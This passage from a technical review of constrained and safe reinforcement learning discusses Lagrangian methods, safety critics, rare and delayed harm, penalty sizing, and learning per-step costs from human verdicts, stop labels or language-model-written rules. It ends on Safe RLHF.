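Three methods from 2026 also leave the cost as it is, though their main tests use less demanding limits.

*CSPO* strengthens a Lagrangian method's correction whenever the agent is over its limit. It divides the excess by the square of the constraint's gradient, which measures how strongly the cost responds to small changes in the policy. The correction is therefore smaller where the cost responds more strongly, to avoid overshooting. On all four navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25, the method earned the most reward of any that stayed within the limit. On *Point Goal*, it earned 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, compared with 21.8 at a cost of 22.0 for PPO-Lagrangian. On a running task called *HalfCheetah*, however,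 another method earned over 40% more reward while staying within the limit.

These results concern agents that use nearly all of their budget, so they provide little evidence about reaching zero cost. The paper also acknowledges that estimates of the cost gradient can become noisy when costs are sparse, which is when an agent most needs help.

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) uses the cost critic to look for better actions to train the policy on. If the critic predicts that an action will exceed the limit, the program tries small random changes to find a nearby action with a lower predicted excess, then trains the policy towards it. The robot still carries out the policy's original action, so this guides learning without blocking unsafe actions.

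With a limit of 25, adding this guidance to a Lagrangian algorithm called TD3-Lag cut its average cost on the easier version of *Point Goal* from 24.1 to 9.6, at almost the same reward. The guided methods were also among the first to bring costs below the limit on most tasks, so an agent can learn to avoid danger sooner without a new cost signal. On *HalfCheetah*, one of them averaged a cost of 0.0 over 500 test episodes, even though the limit was 25. With a limit of 5, the best guided method still averaged 1.8 on *Point Goal*. Liu and colleagues did not test a limit of zero. Their method also depends on the critic, which can't point to a safer action if it has never learned that a place is dangerous.

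*SHAPO* gives more weight to rare unsafe actions. Before each update, it shifts the policy slightly in the direction that makes it worse and calculates the gradient at that shifted policy. In a simplified case with one-dimensional actions and the paper's example setting, an action three standard deviations from the average gets about 30% more weight if it turned out badly and 24% less if it turned out well. Adding SHAPO to several existing algorithms improved safety, reward or both on two Safety Gym tasks and two walking tasks, and reduced the number of very costly episodes. SHAPO can only reweight actions the agent has taken, so it provides no signal about a hazard the agent has never touched.

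### The missing combination

He et al. varied the cost but used two older algorithms. The main experiments on the newer algorithms kept the cost fixed. Neither set of experiments shows what happens when a designer changes both the cost and the algorithm.

A useful experiment would train CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and SB-TRPO on the same tasks with three costs: a plain indicator, an indicator with a margin, and an indicator with a potential term that leaves the constraint unchanged. If the potential term reduced violations as much as the margin did, this would mean that the agents had mainly lacked information, whereas if only the margin reduced violations, they had needed a stricter rule. The experimenter would have to count violations with the plain indicator in every run and also test a lower limit, a comparison missing from the 2017 ablation.

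## Why is it hard to learn from harm that is rare or arrives late?

A Safety Gym robot with the usual budget can spend 25 steps of every episode in a hazard, so it gets plenty of examples to learn from. Serious harm outside a simulator is usually much rarer, and it may appear long after the action that caused it. The training data may therefore contain no examples of the harm. Even if they do contain some, discounting can shrink a late cost to almost nothing, and the label still doesn't identify which action caused the harm. These problems are easy to confuse because each can leave the cost critic predicting a cost near zero, but they affect training differently and need different remedies.

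### Ten thousand quiet episodes

If a policy causes harm in one episode out of 10,000 on average, a designer who tests it for 10,000 episodes has about a 37% chance of seeing no harm. That is (1 − 1/10,000) to the power 10,000.

If the true rate of harm per episode is p, the probability of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a run of n clean episodes shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/n. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean episodes, or 30 million steps in Safety Gym. Wagner and colleagues trained each agent for 20 million steps. The policy changed throughout, so even a clean run of that length would be weaker evidence about the final policy than the formula implies.

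When harm is rare, the multiplier λ adjusts very slowly. Suppose the budget allows harm in one episode out of 10,000, the policy causes it in one out of 1,000, which is ten times the limit, and each training round has 30 episodes. About 97% of rounds contain no harm, and λ falls slightly after each of them. Rounds with harm raise it by more, so λ rises on average, but at a learning rate of 0.035 it takes about 950,000 episodes to get from 1 to 2.

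Rare harm also makes the critic hard to train. If episodes last 1,000 steps and there is one harmful step in 1,000 episodes, only one step in a million is harmful. A critic that predicts zero everywhere is right about all the other steps, so its average error is tiny and training does little to correct it. Harmful examples become even rarer as the agent becomes safer.

### What discounting leaves of a late cost

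At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a cost 200 steps away counts for 13% of an immediate cost, and a cost 500 steps away counts for 0.7%. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, 500 steps is only 50 seconds.

This happens even if the harm follows every time. The critic's correct estimate 500 steps before a cost of 1 is 0.007, which a neural network's ordinary error can easily hide. The multiplier λ usually responds to the full cost, because most programs compare the raw episode total with the budget. But λ would have to reach about 152 to penalize the early action as heavily as λ = 1 penalizes an immediate cost, and at that weight any immediate costs in the same task would far outweigh the reward.

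If the constraint is discounted, late harm counts very little toward it. A discounted budget of 0.01 permits a cost of 1 at step 500 in every episode. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 increases that cost's weight to 61%, but the critic then has to predict much further ahead, which makes its estimates noisier.

### Which action was at fault?

When a cost arrives at step 1,000, any earlier action could have caused it. If the program penalizes all of them equally, it also penalizes the harmless ones, and this error may take many harmful episodes to average out. The cost critic is meant to distinguish the harmful actions from the harmless ones, but it needs enough comparable cases with and without harm.

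Gelo and colleagues trained a critic for driving on sparse labels. It predicted cost at the final unsafe configuration but almost none elsewhere, even where the car was already dangerously close to other vehicles. They address this by spreading the late label over earlier steps.

Poor attribution doesn't directly affect the multiplier, so the multiplier can rise correctly while the critic assigns the penalty to the wrong actions or to none.

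### A multiplier with nothing to multiply

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) study the extreme case in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*. A world model, which is a learned simulator, generates most of the episodes their agents learn from and predicts the costs of those episodes. The multiplier, however, depends on the cost of real episodes.

Their example has one step, two actions and a budget of zero:

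| Action | Reward | True cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model predicts no cost for the unsafe action because its training data did not include the harmful event. The agent scores each action as its reward minus λ times its predicted cost. The safe action scores 0, and the unsafe action scores 1 − λ × 0 = 1, whatever the value of λ. Each real episode has a cost of 1, so λ rises in every round without limit, but the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action. With the correct prediction, that action would score 1 − λ, and the agent would switch to the safe action once λ passed 1.

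An ordinary cost critic can fail in the same way, because λ multiplied by a cost advantage of zero is zero. But the example works only if the model never learns from the real episodes. This agent takes the unsafe action every time, so its new data would soon contain plenty of examples of it. The failure is more realistic when an event is too rare to affect the model's training, or when the model underestimates some dangers more than others.

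Shmueli and Shperberg found that, over windows of 14 steps, the model predicted too little cost in 17 of 18 runs. In the two settings they report in detail, it underestimated cost by about a third. Underestimating every cost by the same proportion would not affect the policy update, because the program rescales the cost advantages first. But uneven errors can change which action the agent prefers.

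Their StarCraft experiments also show that a poor model isn't always the reason agents exceed a cost limit. In a battle with eight units on each side, the cost was the number of units lost, plus the number of survivors if any enemies remained, and the limit was zero. The average cost was 5.28 with the multiplier fixed at zero, 1.75 with it fixed at 1, and 2.05 with the learned multiplier, which had reached only 0.54 after 100,000 steps. The cost predictions were therefore good enough for the penalty to work, but with the multiplier fixed at 5, the agents avoided combat and never won. Each average comes from only three runs, so the small difference between 2.05 and 1.75 could be chance.

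### Safety critics

A safety critic is a network that predicts violations instead of adding up costs. It learns the discounted probability of a future violation from labels of 0 and 1. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train theirs towards this target:

Q(s, a) ← I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × Q(s′, a′)

I(s) is 1 if the current state s is a violation and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy takes there. At a violation the target is 1, regardless of what happens afterwards. Everywhere else it is the next step's estimate multiplied by γ. The target therefore never exceeds 1, whereas the total cost of crossing the oil slowly is 8.

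For example, let A be a position two steps from the oil, B a position one step from it, and C a position inside it. The robot always drives from A to B. From B it enters the oil half the time and otherwise turns away for good. With γ = 0.9 and every estimate starting at zero, repeated updates give:

| Round of updates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 1 |

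The warning moves back one state per round. The true probability of entering the oil is 0.5 from both A and B, but discounting lowers the estimate more at A because the violation is further away.

Srinivasan and colleagues first train the critic on an easier task where failures are tolerable. On the new task, the program rejects any action whose estimated risk of failure exceeds a threshold. They train the critic on this filtered behaviour. Data from an early, unsafe policy would make even a safe action look dangerous, because unsafe actions followed it.

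In one test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 m/s and then at 0.4 m/s. While learning the faster gait, it fell about 5% of the time with the safety critic and about three times as often without it. In a task where a robot hand turns a cube, the filter led to the fewest drops, but an unconstrained agent performed the task better.

They also prove that the filter keeps the discounted risk below the threshold, but the proof's assumptions exclude much of what makes rare harm hard to learn from. The critic has to be exactly right, and its training data must cover the new task. Any action that can lead directly to a failure must do so with a probability above the threshold, which excludes failures that are rare at each step. Discounting also makes distant failures look less risky. With γ = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.05, the filter accepts an action that is certain to cause a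 failure 300 steps later unless the robot changes course, because it estimates the risk at only 0.049. This is harmless if the robot can still recover when the estimate rises, but not if the action has already made recovery impossible.

### Intrinsic fear

An agent can also forget harm it has already experienced. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies this in deep Q-networks, which learn the value of each action from a store of past experience. Once the agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, newer experience gradually replaces the stored examples of it. The network then stops assigning a low value to the actions that led to the catastrophe, and the agent starts taking them again.

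In one demonstration, an agent played a game in which the player earns more reward higher up a hill but falls off if it goes too far. An ordinary agent quickly learned to stop in time. With further training, it began to move uphill regardless of its position, and fell again.

Their method, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe will occur within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the program stores the states that preceded it separately and never discards them. It trains the fear network on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, then subtracts a multiple of its output from the main agent's learning target. On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 episodes.

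In a task where a cart balances a pole, marking only the 5 steps before a catastrophe as dangerous (a fear radius of 5) often failed because the network's warning came too late to save the pole. A radius of 20 worked better. Lipton and colleagues also tried showing the ordinary agent its catastrophes more often, without marking the states before them. This did not help, so the agent apparently needed an earlier warning as well as the memory of the harm.

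Equal sampling, however, makes the network overestimate the probability of harm. Suppose one state in 10,000 comes shortly before a catastrophe. For a state equally typical of the danger store and the safe store, the true probability is then about one in 10,000, but the network outputs 0.5. The output can still rank states by danger, but a designer can't compare it directly with a budget on the probability of harm.

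Subtracting fear also changes the task. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, Lipton and colleagues prove that the average loss of reward is at most the fear weight times the fraction of time the best policy spends in danger states. They used a weight of 40 on the hill, so if that fraction is above 2.5%, the bound is larger than the maximum reward and guarantees nothing.

### How reliable are newer predictors?

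Several methods from 2026 keep the same basic ideas. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) predicts the probability of staying safe over a fixed number of steps. It also stores unsafe examples separately so that they stay in training after violations become rare.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), a safety critic screens options, which are actions that last for several steps. On a large map, a critic trained beforehand brought violations close to zero. When the critic had to learn during the task, the agent still had 87% and 83% fewer violations than the two baselines that also solved the task consistently. Some violations remained because a critic without prior training needs examples of harm to learn from.

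A learned predictor can still miss many violations. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) reports that, across three tasks, a hazard critic had approved the action at between 12.5% and 25.7% of the steps that were followed by a violation. In some of these cases, the action may have been safe and the policy's later actions may have caused the violation.

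Discounting can also make a predictor too cautious. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probability of reaching a goal while avoiding hazards, and discounting makes that estimate too low. A compensation factor greatly reduces this error. Srinivasan and colleagues' critic has the opposite bias because it discounts the probability of failure.

### Stop at the first violation, or carry on?

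Srinivasan and colleagues end an episode at the first failure, while Safety Gym normally lets the robot continue. Stopping there keeps out the useless data that hindered Li and colleagues' driving agents, but the robot then can't practice getting out of a hazard.

Stopping an episode also removes whatever would have happened next from the data. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies agents that learn to reach goals by comparing a state with the states that followed it. If failures end episodes, the standard method overestimates the chance of reaching a goal because it ignores the futures that the failures cut off. The paper corrects this by estimating how much of the future the agent survives to see. The only label this correction needs is whether the episode ended in failure, but the paper doesn't cover costs that don't end the episode.

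A designer who adds this rule to a task with a 0-or-1 cost and a budget of 25 has to change the budget too, because the total cost can no longer exceed 1.

If every step brings a positive reward, an agent that ends the episode by committing a violation loses the remaining rewards. This is a strong deterrent early in the episode and a weak one near the end. If every step brings a penalty, the agent has a reason to finish early, which can make a violation attractive. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where each step has a reward of −1. The goal is two steps away, an unsafe state is one step away, and reaching either ends the episode. The best policy goes straight to the unsafe state, because the total reward is −1 instead of −2.

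Graded costs can create the same incentive. Under Tan and colleagues' smooth field, a robot half a metre from an obstacle incurs a cost of about 0.14 per step. If a collision incurs a cost of about 1 and ends the episode, colliding adds less to the total cost than spending eight more steps at that distance.

Many walking tasks add a constant reward for each time step the robot stays upright. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, removed this bonus from their experiments because it already rewards safety. An experimenter who leaves the bonus in can mistake its effect for that of the cost signal.

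Nangue Tasse and colleagues made a Safety Gym task end at any collision, with a reward of −1. An unconstrained algorithm and two constrained ones with a cost limit of zero all learned short routes that collected reward quickly but often ended in a collision. Replacing the −1 with a larger, learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered the return.

### How large must a one-off penalty be?

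The penalty has to outweigh whatever the agent gains by accepting the harm. Suppose the reward per step lies between r_min and r_max. After an unsafe action, a violation follows within H steps whatever the agent does, and the episode ends with a single penalty P. In the worst case for the designer, the agent earns r_max until the violation, while the safe course earns only r_min for ever:

value of the unsafe action ≤ r_max × (1 − γᴴ) / (1 − γ) − γᴴ × P

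value of the safe action ≥ r_min / (1 − γ)

The penalty is certain to be large enough if the upper limit on the first value is below the lower limit on the second:

P > [(r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max] / (1 − γ)

Thomas and colleagues derive the same condition for a penalty that repeats for ever, which is equivalent to a single penalty once discounted. If the episode continues and the agent can go on earning r_max after the violation, the condition becomes:

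P > (r_max − r_min) / (γᴴ × (1 − γ))

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the required penalties are:

| Steps until the violation | Episode ends | Episode continues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 111 |
| 100 | 173 | 273 |
| 500 | about 15,100 | about 15,200 |

Ending the episode after harm makes a big difference to the penalty needed when harm follows quickly, because the agent also loses its future reward. When harm arrives late, discounting has the larger effect, and the penalty needed is nearly the same whether or not the episode ends. A smaller penalty is often enough in practice, since an unsafe action rarely offers the largest possible gain.

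Rarity raises the penalty further. If a risky action gains g now and causes harm with probability p after H steps, then, leaving aside any reward lost when the episode ends, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only if:

P > g / (p × γᴴ)

For a gain of 1, a probability of one in 10,000 and a delay of 500 steps, P must exceed 1.5 million.

Penalties of this size make learning very noisy. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) show that the variance of the return grows roughly as p × P², where p is the accident rate and P is the penalty. If p is one in a billion and P is a billion, the variance is about a billion, and the program would need about a billion episodes to estimate the average return to within about 1. They therefore put the hard safety limits in a planner that does not learn, and use learning for decisions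 such as when to give way.

The argument is strongest near the end of training. An inexperienced agent has many accidents and can learn from them without enormous penalties, but accidents become too rare to learn from long before their rate falls to one in a billion. Near misses could provide more examples, though the designer then has to decide how much they resemble accidents.

Even a perfectly chosen penalty can't reliably enforce a budget above zero. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, if failure always follows within a bounded time once it is unavoidable, some finite penalty makes the best policy avoid failure wherever it can. Any larger penalty also works, at least in theory. But suppose the designer wants to let the robot cross the oil in at most one episode out of four. The best policy always crosses if the penalty is smaller than the gain from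 crossing, and never crosses if it is larger. If the two are equal, every frequency of crossing gives the same return, so the robot has no incentive to stay within one in four. Lagrangian training can keep the average near the budget by raising and lowering λ around that point, but only if violations are frequent enough to measure.

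## How can late labels or written rules be turned into per-step costs?

Someone who can't define dangerous driving may still be able to watch a drive and judge whether it was acceptable. These verdicts take fairly little effort to collect, but a cost critic has trouble learning from them because they usually arrive late and don't identify the faulty step. Several methods therefore train a separate program to turn verdicts into a cost for every step. If the records contain no violations, a designer can start from a written rule instead.

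### Copying the verdict to every step

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, cut each episode into segments, which can be as short as one step or as long as the episode. An evaluator marks a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. Their algorithm, RLSF, repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and show the evaluator the episodes that contain enough unfamiliar states.
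2. Give every step the label of its segment.
3. Train a classifier to predict this label from a single state and action.
4. Set the cost to 1 wherever the classifier's probability of "safe" is below one half, and to 0 elsewhere.
5. Update the policy with PPO-Lagrangian on this cost.

A more exact approach would estimate each step's probability of being safe and multiply these to get the probability for the segment. But if an untrained network gives each of 500 steps a 90% chance of being safe, the product is about 10⁻²³, and training becomes unstable. Copying the segment's label to every step avoids the product but mislabels any safe step that shares a segment with an unsafe one. Unsafe steps always get the right label, because any segment that contains one is unsafe.

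Suppose the evaluator labels 100 whole episodes, and the robot enters the oil in 60 of them. The oil appears only in unsafe episodes, so it correctly gets a cost of 1. The starting position appears in all 100 episodes, so the classifier gives it a 40% chance of being safe, and it also gets a cost of 1. This error disappears only when most of the stored episodes are safe.

If the labels are correct and cover every state, errors of this kind can only add cost, which tightens the constraint. But the agent may become too cautious and stay that way, because it avoids wrongly flagged states and so collects no new labels for them. Chirra and colleagues raised the budget to compensate, which improved the reward in a task where a wheeled robot drives in circles. However, the agent may exceed the true budget if the increase is larger than the error.

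The RLSF experiments covered eleven benchmark tasks and three driving scenarios. A script with access to the true cost provided the labels in place of a human evaluator. In seven of the benchmark tasks, it gave one label per episode of 500 or 1,000 steps, and the cost budget was zero. On *Walker2d*, where a two-legged robot has a speed limit, the RLSF agent earned a reward of 2,783 and broke the limit on 0.05% of steps after about 4,200 labelled episodes. The best run of PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost earned 2,947 and broke the limit on 0.16% of steps. On the circle task with the wheeled robot, RLSF earned 9.4 compared with 14.3 for PPO-Lagrangian, which fits RLSF's tendency to overestimate cost.

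The other four benchmark tasks and the driving scenarios used segments of a single step, so they didn't test late labels. In *Point Goal*, the script labelled about 7,900 episodes of 1,000 steps, or nearly 8 million steps, which is more than any human evaluator could label. The robot touches small obstacles only briefly in that task, so longer segments greatly increased the overestimation and hurt performance. In the driving scenarios, an untrained agent was so unsafe that almost every long segment would have been labelled unsafe, and the classifier would have had few safe segments to compare them with.

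A learned cost can also carry over to another robot. The researchers trained a cost with a point-shaped robot, leaving out inputs specific to that robot, and used it unchanged to train the four-legged Doggo. On the circle task, Doggo earned 2.00 and broke the rule on 0.18% of steps, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% under the true cost. This partly supports Ray and colleagues' conjecture that prohibitions transfer well, although only the robot changed, not the task.

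### Scores that multiply to the verdict

RLSF requires the designer to know the budget, but *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) assumes that the designer knows neither the cost nor the budget. In the paper's example, leaving the lane to avoid a pothole may be fine at low speed but unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. The evaluator judges only whether the episode has stayed acceptable up to a given point. Once an episode becomes unacceptable, it stays unacceptable.

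A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the episode, gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The scores multiply to the estimated probability that no violation has occurred yet:

Pr(no violation by step t) = score₁ × score₂ × … × scoreₜ

Training adjusts the scores until these products match the evaluator's labels. The program then converts each score into a cost:

cost at step t = −log(scoreₜ)

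Suppose four steps have scores of 1, 0.99, 0.9 and 0.1. Their product is about 0.09, which indicates that a violation has probably occurred. Each step's cost is the negative logarithm of its score, so the costs are 0, 0.01, 0.11 and 2.30, for a total of 2.42. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which an ordinary constrained algorithm can handle. The program caps each step's cost at 7 to keep training stable.

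The designer chooses the share of episodes that should be acceptable, and the budget is the negative natural logarithm of that share, which is 0.105 for 90%. This budget is stricter than the target. If all other episodes have zero cost, the budget allows only about 4.4% of episodes to resemble the one above, while the 90% target would allow about 11%. The gap grows as the network assigns bad episodes a lower probability of being acceptable.

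In the simulated tests, an episode became unacceptable when its total indicator cost passed 25. The learned cost tended to peak around the step that pushed the total over this limit, even though that step may be no more dangerous than the 25 unsafe steps before it. The learned cost therefore depends on what happened earlier, so Low and colleagues give the network's running summary to both the policy and the cost critic.

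The tests covered twelve tasks with eight runs each. The script gave a label every 20 steps on eight of the tasks, which narrows the violation down to a short stretch, and every 5 steps on the other four. The network also started from earlier labelled data. Average costs after training were below 25 on all twelve tasks. PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost was below 25 on seven tasks, and a simpler method that estimated the cost and the budget separately was below 25 on five.

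The comparison with PPO-Lagrangian is a little unfair, because that algorithm targets an average cost of 25 and naturally lands on either side, while TraCeS is designed to keep 90% of episodes within 25. The reported averages also don't show whether TraCeS met the 90% target. TraCeS often earned less reward, such as 2,373 on the running task *HalfCheetah*, against 3,008 with the true cost.

With 1,000 labelled episodes, average costs stayed below 25 on all twelve tasks, usually with less reward. When each episode had one label, given at the end, average costs exceeded the limit on two of four tasks even with 5,000 labelled episodes, reaching 51 on *HalfCheetah*. When the researchers made 5% of labels wrong, the cost on a hopping task rose from 18 to 34. It was 49 when 20% were wrong. Costs on the other three tasks stayed under the limit at error rates of 5% and 10%. The paper describes the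 method as robust to moderate noise, which fits those three tasks better than the hopping task.

In one small test, a human evaluator labelled 100 episodes per run by whether a simulated robot fell within 150 steps. After training, the robot stayed up in 20 of 30 test episodes with TraCeS, 15 with RLSF and 10 with the simpler method. The order is encouraging, but a difference of five episodes could easily be due to chance.

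### Differencing a running prediction

TraCeS estimates whether a violation has already happened. Gelo and colleagues instead predict whether one will happen, so their cost can rise before the agent reaches the hazard. Their method, Redistribution-based Cost Inference, is for offline learning, in which the agent trains only on a fixed set of recorded episodes. A supervisor stops an episode at its first unsafe step. Stopped episodes have a total cost of 1, and all others have a total cost of 0.

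The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a recurrent network to predict an episode's total cost from the steps so far.
2. Set each step's cost to the change in the prediction at that step.
3. Add the difference between the true total and the last prediction to the final step.
4. Train a policy on the recorded episodes with these costs.

In this example, the robot turns towards the oil at step 3. In one episode it then drives in, and in the other it turns away just in time:

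| Step | Prediction, enters the oil | Step cost | Prediction, turns away | Step cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.50 − 0.10 = −0.60 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0 |

Half of the first episode's cost now falls on the turn, and in the second episode the robot receives a negative cost for escaping. The correction in the final step makes each episode's total cost match its label however poor the predictions are, so the constraint on the undiscounted total stays the same.

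Matching totals don't guarantee useful step costs, because training measures the network's error only on the complete episode. A network could predict 0 until the car is almost touching another vehicle and then jump to 1. It would have no error, but its step costs would just repeat the original late label. The published examples show costs rising earlier than that, so the network did learn something about the car's approach to the other vehicle.

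### How well did it work?

The researchers recorded 5,000 episodes in each of two simulated environments. In the highway task, a car earns reward for speed, and an automatic script acts as the supervisor, stopping the car when it comes within 0.2 units of another vehicle. In the other task, a robot arm with seven joints must reach a target without putting its hand into a spherical hazard. The recorded behaviour came from agents trained to ignore safety, except that half of the data for the main highway results came from random driving.

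They compared four ways of setting the cost, all with the same offline learning algorithm. The first ignored costs, and the second used only the late label. The third used a classifier to estimate how likely a state and action were to belong to an unsafe episode and how likely they were to be the stopping point, then added the two estimates. The fourth was the new method. For each, they tried five budgets, trained three policies per setting, and tested the policy with the fewest violations in 1,000 new episodes.

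Redistribution had the fewest violations in both environments. Gelo and colleagues report a roughly fivefold reduction in violations but don't name the baseline. On the highway, they found no statistically significant loss of return compared with the agent that ignored costs (p = 0.35), but with only about five runs per method, the test could miss a substantial loss. Choosing the policy with the fewest violations also requires trial runs, which may not be possible for a designer limited to recorded data.

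Redistribution kept its advantage on the highway whether the recordings came from trained agents, random driving or a mixture. The advantage also held under two kinds of labelling error. In one test, the researchers moved each stopping point by up to 15 steps in either direction. In the other, they reversed the labels of 20% of episodes, placing a false stopping point at a random step in those that had been safe. Violations rose more sharply with the late label and the classifier than with redistribution.

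### Are stop labels enough?

Gelo and colleagues conclude that stop labels contain enough information for safe offline learning without richer feedback. Their experiments support this for two tasks in which the danger is close by and visible in the state. But a stop label marks the first unsafe step, which is more information than a label for the whole episode provides. The harm in these tasks was also immediate, so the method had to trace it back only through the steps leading up to the danger. The results don't show that it could link an injury to a mistake made 500 steps earlier.

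The paper acknowledges that its scores capture association, not causation. Suppose drivers in the recordings brake hard mainly when another car cuts in, so hard braking often comes shortly before a violation. If the state includes the other car, the network can compare braking with not braking in the same situation and learn that braking helps. If the other car is in a blind spot, the network learns only that braking and violations occur together, and it may assign a cost to braking even when braking is the best available action.

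Even if the state includes everything relevant, the predictions depend on what the recorded drivers did next. If most of them approached slow traffic at high speed and braked too late, the approach gets a high cost. Episodes in which someone braked in time would give braking a negative cost that offsets this, but the recordings may contain none. The method then assigns the cost to a risky situation, although the actual mistake was the failure to brake. RLSF and TraCeS can correct some of these errors because their agents keep producing new episodes for the evaluator to label.

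An agent trained on such costs may learn to avoid the whole situation. With a strict budget, the highway agent kept far away from other cars and then left the highway, and the robot arm stayed away from the hazard even when that meant missing its target. The strict budget alone could explain this behavior, but so could a cost that marks situations instead of faulty actions.

Another problem is that the step costs depend on the history, but the cost critic receives only the current state and action. In the table above, entering the oil has a cost of only 0.40 because the robot has already incurred 0.50 for turning towards it. In another episode, the same final step could have a cost near 1 if the network had not predicted it. The critic therefore has to average over different histories. The running summary in TraCeS would address this.

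### Asking a language model to write the cost

All three methods need examples of violations, and careful operators may produce none. If someone stops a robot whenever it is about to hit an obstacle, every recorded state counts as safe, even those from which the robot would have crashed a moment later. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) instead use a written rule, which a language model converts into code.

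They prompt the language model to act as an expert Python programmer and write a function that returns 1 for an unsafe observation and 0 for a safe one. The prompt includes the safety rule in words and a description of what each number in the robot's observation means. They also instruct the language model to be "a little more conservative" and count situations close to a violation as unsafe.

The program then checks that the function flags every sample in a set of up to 100 known violations and between 10% and 30% of the safe samples. If either check fails, the program reports the result to the language model and asks for a new version, up to ten times.

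In one task, a robot pushes a box between hazards and pillars. The written rule forbids coming within 0.3 m of a hazard or touching a pillar. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote three versions:

| Version | Hazard: unsafe within | Pillar: unsafe within | Safe samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| Second | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| Third | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | Accepted as final |

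The result is an indicator with a margin, much like those that He and colleagues tuned by hand. The paper acknowledges that a human expert could write and refine the same function. The language model saves labour, and it can use the test against recorded data to choose the margin.

The program also needs examples of danger, which a cost function alone doesn't produce, so it learns from the recordings to predict the robot's next state. It then simulates slightly random actions from recorded states, usually for one step, and keeps the predicted outcomes that the cost function flags. From these it learns which states are likely to lead to a violation.

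Xue and colleagues added this procedure to three existing offline algorithms and tested them on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, after removing all violations from the training data. They scaled rewards so that the lowest return in the recordings is 0 and the highest is 1. They divided costs by 10 and counted an agent as safe if the result was at most 1, which allows an average of 10 unsafe steps per episode.

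| Algorithm | Scaled cost, before and after | Safe tasks out of 17, before and after | Scaled reward, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 6.99, 1.44 | 2, 8 | 0.38, 0.19 |
| CAPS | 4.96, 0.69 | 1, 12 | 0.38, 0.11 |
| FISOR | 10.70, 0.60 | 0, 15 | 0.50, 0.14 |

This is a large gain in safety, but some of the agents make little progress on their tasks. On the four tasks where a robot must press buttons, FISOR's scaled reward fell to between −0.03 and 0.08, close to the worst recorded return. Some loss was unavoidable because the original rewards came partly from breaking the rules.

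### What the extra caution forbids

In the box-pushing task, widening the limit from 0.30 m to 0.45 m makes the forbidden area around each hazard 2.25 times as large. The robot may no longer pass midway between two hazards 0.8 m apart, although the written rule allows it. The rule also lets the robot work right beside a pillar without touching it, but the final function forbids coming within 0.60 m.

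The target of 10% to 30% makes this caution depend on the data. The written rule permits every safe sample, so the program is designed to find a function that forbids some permitted behaviour. If a very careful operator had made the recordings, the function would still have to flag at least 10% of the samples, however far the robot had stayed from danger. If the operator had been reckless, a margin of the same width would flag more samples, and the program might reject it as too cautious.

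A stricter threshold can also make up for a poor measurement. *Walker2d* has a speed limit of about 2.34, but the observation gives the robot's speed only at the end of each step, which can differ from its speed during the step. A function with a 5% margin missed two of the 100 known violations, and one with a 10% margin missed one. The final version flags any speed above 1.99, including some that the rule allows.

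To measure the effect of the instruction to be cautious, Xue and colleagues ran FISOR with the new procedure but without that instruction. On average, the instruction lowered the scaled cost from 1.51 to 0.60 and the scaled reward from 0.17 to 0.14, so it made agents much safer with little loss of reward. But the effect varied between tasks. On *HalfCheetah*, the agent had no violations with or without the instruction, so the instruction reduced its reward from 0.81 to 0.48 with no reduction in violations.

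The method also requires the observation to contain whatever the rule mentions. If the rule forbids approaching wet floors and the robot can't sense water, no function of its observations can enforce the rule. The choice of language model also matters: Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as o4-mini, with an average scaled cost of 0.61, while DeepSeek R1 reached 0.97.

### One harm score for a whole response

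A language model writes its response in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token is an action. People usually judge the response as a whole, so the harm label comes after the last token. The 2023 method *Safe RLHF* applied constrained learning to this case. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on scores learned from people's judgements. *Safe RLHF* learns a reward from judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost from judgements of harm.

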